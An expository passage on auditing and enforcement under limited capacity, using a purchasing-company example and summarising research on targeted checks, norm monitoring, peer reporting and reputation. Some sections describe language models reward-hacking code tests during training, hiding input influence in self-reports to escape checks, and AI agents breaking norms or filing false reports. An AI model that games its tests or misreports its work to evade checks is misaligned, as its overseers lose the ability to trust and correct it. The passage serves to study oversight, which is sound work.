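| 1% | 6.5 minutes | 46 | −$84 |
| 6.1% | 9.3 minutes | 32 | $0 |
| 10% | 11.4 minutes | 26 | +$37 |
| 100% | 60 minutes | 5 | +$169 |

If vendors steer less than about 6% of orders, steering loses money and they have a reason to stop. Above that, it is profitable and others have a reason to join in. With the same vendors, penalty and employee, compliance can therefore end up almost full or almost absent, depending on how much steering there is at the start. Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, find that multiple outcomes like these arise naturally when an enforcer fixes its resources in advance and can't easily expand them later.

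A temporary increase in capacity can have a lasting effect. If every vendor steered every order, the company would need about 32 hours of checking a day to make steering unprofitable. Once the vendors stopped steering, it could go back to 5 hours a day.

Kleiman's alternative, "dynamic concentration", needs no extra capacity. In the two-person example, the enforcer announces that if both break the rule, it will punish Al. Al then obeys, so Bob is certain to be punished if he breaks the rule, and he obeys too.

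The purchasing company could begin by checking only three vendors, who place 150 orders a day between them. Even if they steered every order, the employee could check 5, or 3.3%, which is just enough to make steering a losing choice. Once the three comply, checking them at that rate takes 10 minutes a day per vendor, so the employee can add a fourth vendor, then a fifth. Checking a new vendor at the same rate would take 100 minutes a day if it steered every order. The employee has 300 minutes a day, which is enough to add even the last vendor, since the other 19 need 190. Vendors can steer orders freely until they are added, and the company has to tolerate those losses in the meantime.

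Tax authorities face a larger version of this problem. *Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon, 2022) shows that random enforcement with limited capacity can lead to either high or low compliance. In theory, if taxpayers have no behavioural frictions, enforcing in a suitable order of priority makes high compliance the only outcome consistent with rational behaviour.

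In *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (2024), Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang report a test with a district of Lima on a sample of 13,432 property taxpayers. They ranked taxpayers by expected revenue per unit of enforcement capacity. Threatening only a small batch with collection at a time made the threats more credible, and each repayment freed capacity for the next batch. They estimate that this method would raise revenue by roughly 10% with the same number of collection actions, using a model based partly on assumptions about how taxpayers respond.

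Concentration relies on the vendors deciding separately. If one company ran all 20 purchasing agents, it could keep steering orders through the first three just to keep the employee busy. Those three agents would earn about $29,000 a day in commissions and pay $30,000 in penalties, so the company would lose about $1,000 on them. Meanwhile, the other 17 agents could steer 850 orders and earn $170,000.

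## Choosing what to check with a limited budget

An enforcer who adds vendors one at a time is already choosing where to check instead of leaving it to chance. Checking orders uniformly at random requires no knowledge of the orders and gives an unbiased estimate of the violation rate. But an enforcer who knows something about the orders can often find more violations with the same number of checks.

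Suppose 100 of the purchasing company's 1,000 daily orders are for custom-made goods, and 5% of these break the rule, compared with 0.5% of the other 900. With 50 checks a day, the company would find about 0.5 violations on average if it sampled from all orders, and 2.5 if it sampled only from custom orders. But checking only custom orders would tell it nothing about the other 900, so it might check 40 custom orders and 10 of the rest, and find about 2 violations a day. To estimate the overall rate, it has to count each violation found among the custom orders as 100/40 = 2.5 bad orders, and each one found among the rest as 900/10 = 90. The estimated total is right on average, but it jumps by 90 with each violation found in those 10 checks.

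Deterring violations requires a different division of checks, based on what the vendor could gain rather than how often it has broken the rule. If steering a custom order earns a $1,000 commission, steering any other order earns $50, and the penalty is $3,800, the company has to check 20.8% of custom orders and 1.3% of the rest, or about 33 orders a day. Checking every type of order at the rate needed for custom orders would take 208 checks a day.

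### Deciding what to observe

An enforcer may have to choose which actions it will be able to see before it chooses which ones to check. *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems* (Criado, 2018) treats this as a budgeting problem. The monitor starts with a budget, a set of norms, and a set of observation resources such as sensors. It also has a list of possible actions, including what must be true before each one and what it changes. Each resource has a cost and reveals certain actions and facts. Each norm requires or forbids one action, and has one condition that activates it and another that ends it.

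Criado's example is a smart home with three norms. Nobody may raise the thermostat, nobody may lower it, and nobody may open the window while the air conditioner is on. The budget is 5 units. A controller that reveals everything done to the air conditioner and thermostat costs 5, and a window sensor costs 1.

The monitor values a set of resources by its coverage. For each norm, it works out what share of the elements needed to judge compliance (the action and the two conditions) the resources reveal, then adds up the shares. The controller covers both thermostat norms completely and two of the three elements of the window norm, so it is worth 1 + 1 + 2/3, or about 2.7. The window sensor is worth 1/3. Both together would be worth 3 but cost 6, so the monitor buys the controller.

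If someone then turns on the air conditioner, raises the temperature and opens the window, the monitor detects one of the two violations. With only the window sensor, it would detect neither, because the sensor would record that the window was open but not that the air conditioner was on.

Comparing every possible set soon becomes impractical, since 50 resources form about 10^15 sets. The problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But coverage has diminishing returns, meaning that a resource never adds more to a large set than it would add to a smaller set contained in it. Criado therefore uses a known algorithm that builds two sets step by step, considering only resources that fit the remaining budget. It builds one set by adding the resource that increases coverage most, and the other by adding the resource that increases coverage most per unit of budget. The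 monitor keeps the better set, which is guaranteed to reach at least ½(1 − 1/e), or about 32%, of the best possible coverage and usually gets much closer. The running time grows with the square of the number of resources, and in proportion to the numbers of norms, facts and actions.

In simulations with randomly generated norms and resources, this monitor detected 7% to 16% more violations and fulfilments than one that bought the cheapest resources first. In cases small enough to try every set of resources, it detected 89% as many violations and fulfilments as the best set. Criado also tested an earlier method that predicts the agents' next actions and changes what it watches at every step. That method did 1% to 4% better, which was not statistically significant, and took several times as long.

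On four standard planning problems, however, the fixed selection detected 17% to 114% more violations than the changing one. Almost any action was possible in three of these problems, so predictions were poor. Changing the selection also makes omissions hard to detect, because the monitor has to watch for an obligatory action the whole time the obligation is in force to establish that the agent never did it.

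Coverage is only a proxy for detecting violations. The controller counts as covering two-thirds of the window norm, although the controller alone can never reveal a violation. The purchasing company could make a similar mistake by paying for records of suppliers' prices but not of their delivery dates. It needs both to tell whether a cheaper supplier could have delivered on time, so most orders can't be checked with only one.

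A fixed selection also leaves some norms permanently unmonitored. The simulated agents did not exploit this, because they acted at random or pursued goals without regard to the monitor. A vendor that knew which records the company kept could break the rules that can only be checked with other records.

### Deciding which agents to watch

The earlier method comes from Criado and Such (2016), in *Selective Norm Monitoring*, which considers a monitor that can watch only some agents at a time. At each step, it lists what each agent could do next and ranks the agents by

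(share of those actions that might break or fulfil a norm) × (share that certainly would).

The two shares differ when the monitor is unsure which norms currently apply.

The paper's example is a file-sharing system where users must not open a file that someone else has open. One user hasn't logged in and can only start a session, so the monitor can assume that action without checking. Another has a file open and can upload, download or close it, but the norm doesn't cover any of these actions. A third can log out, open the same file or open a different one. Opening the same file would certainly break the norm, so this user's rank is 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.11, while the other two users' ranks are zero. A monitor that can watch only one user therefore watches the third.

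Criado and Such compared this ranking with random selection. In one set of simulations, they generated agents, actions and norms at random. In another, doctors received requests for patients' data, and each doctor randomly decided whether to check the confidentiality laws of their US state before sending the data. The table shows the share of violations detected.

| Agents watched | Random norms, random selection | Random norms, ranking | Doctors, random selection | Doctors, ranking |
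|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 26% | 20% | 33% |
| 40% | 26% | 43% | 40% | 57% |
| 60% | 40% | 61% | 60% | 77% |
| 80% | 52% | 76% | 80% | 95% |

Criado and Such calculated that ranking detected 57% more violations on average in the first set and 32% more in the second. Ranking needs only a list of what an agent is able to do, not information about its character. But the simulated doctors didn't respond to the monitoring. A real doctor whose patients rarely fall under these laws would rank low and might soon notice that they weren't being monitored.

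Criado and Such suggest giving more weight to agents that turn out to break norms more often than others. This can mislead an enforcer who checks only the agents with bad records. If two vendors steer equally often and the company happens to catch one first, that vendor gets more checks and its record gets worse, while the other's stays clean because nobody examines its orders.

### Directing a strong check during training

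Targeting can also help when a developer trains a language model and can thoroughly check only some of its answers. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write code. They first ran a weak test on every program, which the model could cheat by supplying its own test function. Running the problem's real tests revealed the cheating. They started with a 4-billion-parameter model that cheated in 24% of its programs, and ran the real tests on up to a third of the programs that passed the weak test.

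The training method samples 16 programs for each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A cheating program therefore gains most when few others pass. If *k* of *K* programs pass, the strength of the reinforcement is

√((*K* − 1)(*K* − *k*) / (*Kk*)).

With 16 programs, this is 3.75 for a passing program if it is the only one to pass, 1.68 if four pass and 0.56 if twelve pass. Li and colleagues therefore checked the groups with the fewest passes first. A pass scored 3.5, an ordinary failure 0.5 and a program caught cheating −2.5, so the gap between cheating and failing was the same as the gap between failing and passing.

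This rule was compared with random checks that had the same penalty and budget. Each method had three training runs, except for the run without strong checks.

| Programs given the strong check | Cheating in the last 10 of 40 training steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Individual programs at random | 46–56% |
| Whole groups at random | 36–52% |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | Close to 0% |

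The targeted rule also used only about half as many strong checks, because its budget was a share of the passing programs and fewer passed once cheating stopped. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of its checks caught a cheat, compared with 44% to 46% for random groups. This modest lead suggests that much of the benefit came from catching the cheats that training would have reinforced most. (In the training experiment by Wang and colleagues, targeted audits gained no more per check than random ones.)

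Targeting did not make up for too few checks or too weak a penalty. Cheating stayed above 40% when the budget covered a tenth of the passing programs, though covering a fifth was enough. When a caught program was only scored as an ordinary failure, targeted checks did no better than random ones. Cheating then spread to groups where most programs passed, which the rule checked last. Groups with at least 12 passes contained about half of all cheats at first and more than 80% later.

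Random checks can also stop cheating if the penalty is large enough to make up for their rarity. In a second test, based on arithmetic puzzles, Li and colleagues scored caught programs −5.94 instead of −0.8. This nearly eliminated cheating, but the models solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new problems than they did after training with targeted checks. Checking every passing program gave about the same accuracy as targeting but took more than three times as many checks, so the loss came from the randomness of the updates, not from discouraging cheating. These results come from two small models and short training runs, and depend on the strong check being reliable.

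### When the agent's own report decides

The developer can observe how many programs pass. If an enforcer instead relies on what an agent says about its own work, the agent has a reason to say whatever attracts the fewest checks.

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen even when the scoring rule rewards honesty. A language model answers a question, then rates from 0 to 1 how much each part of the input influenced its answer. If the question is which of two candidates a manager will hire, for instance, the parts include the candidates' identities, their experience and the job's requirements. To check a rating, the verifier replaces that part of the input three times and records the fraction of replacements that change the answer. The model's penalty is the squared difference between its rating and that fraction.

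Suppose a part changes the answer half the time. Three replacements can't give a result of exactly 0.5, so an honest rating of 0.5 loses 0.25/3, or 0.083, on average. A rating of zero loses 0.333. The honest rating therefore does better if the verifier chooses its checks without looking at the ratings. But if the verifier checks each part in proportion to its rating, a model that rates everything zero is never checked and loses nothing.

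Zhang and colleagues computed what a model that perfectly maximised its score would do. When the verifier distributed its checks in proportion to the ratings, the model rated 63% of the parts honestly and gave the other 37% a rating of zero. When the verifier distributed its checks without regard to the ratings, the model was always honest. When the verifier reserved 10% of its budget for random checks and distributed the rest by rating, 98% of ratings were honest. A bonus for each part that the model claimed as important did not solve the problem, because the model then claimed influence for parts that had none.

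When five commercial language models could see the expected reward for each possible report, they nearly always hid influence under proportional checks and told the truth under independent ones. When they read only a description of the checking rule, they chose the truthful report much less often. Current models therefore seem better at following an incentive that someone has worked out for them than at working it out themselves.

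The 10% figure depends on how precise each check is. Zhang and colleagues derive the smallest random share that makes complete honesty better than rating everything zero. With three replacements per check, their formula gives a share of about 45% for an input with five parts, two of which each change the answer half the time. With 30 replacements, the share falls to 8%. The proof doesn't cover reports that are only partly false, but the calculations for the 98% result did allow for them.

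The purchasing company would need to make a larger share of its checks random. In the experiment, the only gain from a false rating is fewer checks, whereas a vendor that steers an order also earns a commission. Suppose the company uses 45 checks on orders that the vendor's program marks as doubtful and 5 on orders drawn at random from all 1,000. A steered order that the program marks as routine then has only a 0.5% chance of being checked, so the penalty would have to be $39,800 to deter a $200 commission. Because the vendor can avoid the other checks by having its program mark steered orders as routine, the random checks have to be frequent enough to deter steering by themselves.

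### Checking the claims that pay

Reports are a better guide when a false one pays only if it claims something valuable. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* studies agents that claim to belong to a category, such as applicants for a benefit who report their assets. Each category *k* brings a payment, pay(*k*), and an audit reveals whether the claim is true. A false claim earns

pay(*k*) − *p*ₖ × pen(*k*),

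where *p*ₖ is the probability of an audit and pen(*k*) the penalty. If one false claim earns more than the others, everyone who lies will choose it. The overseer can therefore set the probabilities so that no false claim earns more than some amount *u*:

*p*ₖ = (pay(*k*) − *u*) / pen(*k*).

Agents tell the truth if doing so pays them more than *u* and lie if it pays them less. Claims that pay less than *u* need no audits.

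For example, many independent vendors might charge the company $10 for a routine order, $20 for a complex one and $30 for an emergency, with a $100 penalty for a false claim. To make everyone honest, *u* must be just under $10. The company must then audit slightly more than 10% of complex claims and 20% of emergency claims, and no routine ones. If the day's 1,000 orders include 200 complex ones and 100 emergencies, this takes about 40 audits. Auditing 5% of all claims would take 50, but a false emergency claim would earn $25 on average.

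Widespread false claims can also be a stable outcome because, as with steered orders, each one makes the others less likely to be audited. If every vendor claims an emergency, 50 audits cover only 5% of the claims, so each false claim earns $25, more than an honest claim for a routine or complex order. To guard against this, the paper assumes that agents settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the overseer. In this example, the company must be able to make more than 100 audits a day to rule out the bad outcome, even though it would need only 40 if vendors were honest.

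The best policy may also tolerate some lying. If few agents belong in the lowest category, the audits needed to keep them honest can reduce the overseer's payoff more than their false claims would. Agents who are indifferent between lying and telling the truth may also lie. In one of the paper's examples, all agents lie if the audit rate for the higher claim is below 25%, and all tell the truth if it is above. The overseer's worst-case payoff is 0.25 at exactly 25% and jumps to nearly 1.9 just above it. An enforcer should therefore audit somewhat more often than the estimated threshold, particularly if it has only a rough estimate of what agents could gain by lying.

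When audits have a cost but no fixed limit, the overseer gains nothing by waiting to see how many agents make each claim before setting audit probabilities, as long as penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments. The company could then publish its audit rates in advance.

### Paying agents to check one another

Other agents may find violations that the enforcer has no time to look for, but they need a reason to look. For example, an employee needs six minutes to find out whether a cheaper supplier could have delivered on time. A supplier that lost the order already knows its own price and delivery date, and if it shows the company its offer, the employee can confirm it in seconds.

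Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, design a scheme that pays agents in tokens for finding violations. It doesn't rely on fines, which an agent could avoid by leaving the system and rejoining under another name. The example is a website where agents post content and some posts break a rule, for instance by including copyrighted images. At first the violations are accidental and make up a known share *b* of posts. Each post then goes through these steps:

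1. The agent that wants to post pays one token to a randomly chosen agent that has room for more.
2. It asks for volunteers to check the post. Every agent with fewer than a certain number of tokens volunteers, and the system picks one at random.
3. If the post follows the rules, it appears on the site and the checker receives nothing.
4. If the post breaks a rule, the system discards it, and a randomly chosen agent with enough tokens pays the checker 1/*b* tokens.

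If 2% of posts break a rule, an agent that finds a violation receives 50 tokens. A check earns 0.02 × 50 = 1 token on average, enough for one post. Checking is worthwhile if it takes less effort than a post is worth and the agent doesn't mind waiting to use its tokens. An agent that never checks eventually has to rely on the tokens it receives by chance. Leaving and rejoining doesn't help, because newcomers start with no tokens.

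Tokens only move between agents, so their total stays the same. If there were too many, most agents would have plenty and nobody would volunteer to check. If there were too few, agents would often lack the tokens to post. Alechina and colleagues prove that, if there are enough agents and they are patient enough, the scheme has an equilibrium in which someone checks every post. In simulations, 1,000 agents were enough for the distribution of tokens to settle quickly. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody ever checks, so the system should announce a threshold for agents to use.

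Perfect enforcement is impossible when agents break the rule on purpose, because nobody would have a reason to check if there were no violations. The same is true in the inspection game between the company and its vendor.

The scheme therefore aims for a small violation rate *β*\*, pays 1/*β*\* tokens for each discovery, and checks only some posts. If a bad post is worth *κ* times as much as a good one, agents are indifferent when the probability of a check is 1 − 1/*κ*. When the observed violation rate *β* moves well away from the target, the system changes this probability to

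1 − *β*\* / (*βκ*).

With *κ* at 1.25 and a target of 1%, the system normally checks 20% of posts. If violations rise to 2%, it checks 60%, which makes breaking the rule unprofitable.

Alechina and colleagues point out that groups of agents could cheat by volunteering to check posts and then approving each other's bad ones. Choosing checkers at random limits this. If 10 of 1,000 volunteers belong to such a group, one of them gets the job about 1% of the time. The scheme also assumes that a checker who finds a violation can prove it using almost no resources. This is realistic when the proof is a losing supplier's written offer, but not when the accusation is that a vendor treats suppliers unfairly.

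### Deciding which reports deserve a check

When accusations are hard to prove, agents can use false ones against their competitors. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this with language-model agents in three simulated environments. In one, agents advertised products on social media and competed for users' votes. In another, chatbot services competed to give the better answer. In the third, fishing companies shared a lake whose fish stock could collapse. Each environment had written norms, such as a ban on deceptive claims, and agents could report one another.

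Half of the agents in each simulation were bad actors. Some had instructions to win aggressively or to misuse the reporting system. Others ran on a model that Ye and Steinhardt had trained on bad advice and insecure computer code unrelated to advertising, chatbots or fishing. Under the simplest rule, the system removed any agent that another agent reported.

The agents trained on bad advice and code broke the norms more often, and in the advertising and chatbot environments they also filed many false reports. In those two environments, the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. The badly trained agents' reports were mostly accurate in the fishing environment. Ye and Steinhardt suggest this is because overfishing by others hurts even a selfish agent, whereas an advertiser benefits from the removal of any rival. By the same reasoning, a losing supplier has an equal motive to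 report an order whether it was steered or honest.

Having a small language model check every report before removing anyone helped, but every report then used up a check, and an agent whose report failed could simply file another. Ye and Steinhardt therefore gave each agent a reputation based on its earlier reports:

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*),

where *v* is the number of its reports that checks confirmed and *f* the number that they rejected. A new agent starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused agent, and the system runs a check when that score reaches 2/3. It then updates the reporters' reputations and resets the score. A new agent can thus trigger a check alone, while agents with poor records need support.

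An agent can exploit this formula by mixing true and false reports. A second version therefore penalizes each false report more than the one before, replacing *f* with *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*). The table shows the effect when *k* is 3.

| Confirmed reports | Rejected reports | Reputation, simple version | Reputation, escalating version | Such reports needed for a check, escalating version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
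| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 4 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 4 |

If an honest agent makes a mistake and has one report rejected, it also needs six confirmed reports before it can trigger a check alone again.

Ye and Steinhardt tested five rules against four kinds of bad actors in each of three environments, for a total of 12 settings. They scored each rule by how well it removed violators while sparing compliant agents. A score of 1 means the rule did no better than removing agents at random.

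| Rule | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Check every report | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Check every report and remove reporters whose reports fail | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Simple reputation | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| Escalating reputation | 1.77 | 4.47 |

The escalating version was among the two most accurate rules in 11 of the 12 settings and a close third in the other. It used between 63% and 171% as much of the checking model's capacity as checking every report did, and used less in 8 of the 12 settings. Removing failed reporters worked best against agents explicitly instructed to abuse the system, and worst when good agents sometimes made mistakes or the checking model wrongly rejected their reports.

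These results favour escalating reputation for an enforcer who doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect. They don't show whether reports find more violations than random checks, because Ye and Steinhardt did not include random checks in the comparison. Reports also can't reveal a violation that no other agent notices or has a reason to mention. For example, suppliers have no reason to complain if the purchasing agent buys more than the company needs.

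### What each method needs

Uniform sampling requires only a complete list of actions and a draw that nobody can influence. Each way of improving on it adds a requirement. Ranking agents or orders by risk requires a model of where violations happen, which goes out of date when agents adapt to it. Choosing what to check based on what agents say requires their statements to be honest, or penalties and random checks strong enough to make them honest. Relying on other agents to report violations requires that they can see the violations, gain by reporting them, and lose by lying.

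An enforcer can use a small random sample to check whether these requirements still hold. If the purchasing company uses 10 of its 50 daily checks on orders that its risk model ranks low and nobody has reported, it makes 200 such checks in 20 working days. If all are clean, the violation rate among those orders is probably below 1.5%. If several are bad, the company knows it is looking in the wrong places, which it could not have learned from the other 40 daily checks.
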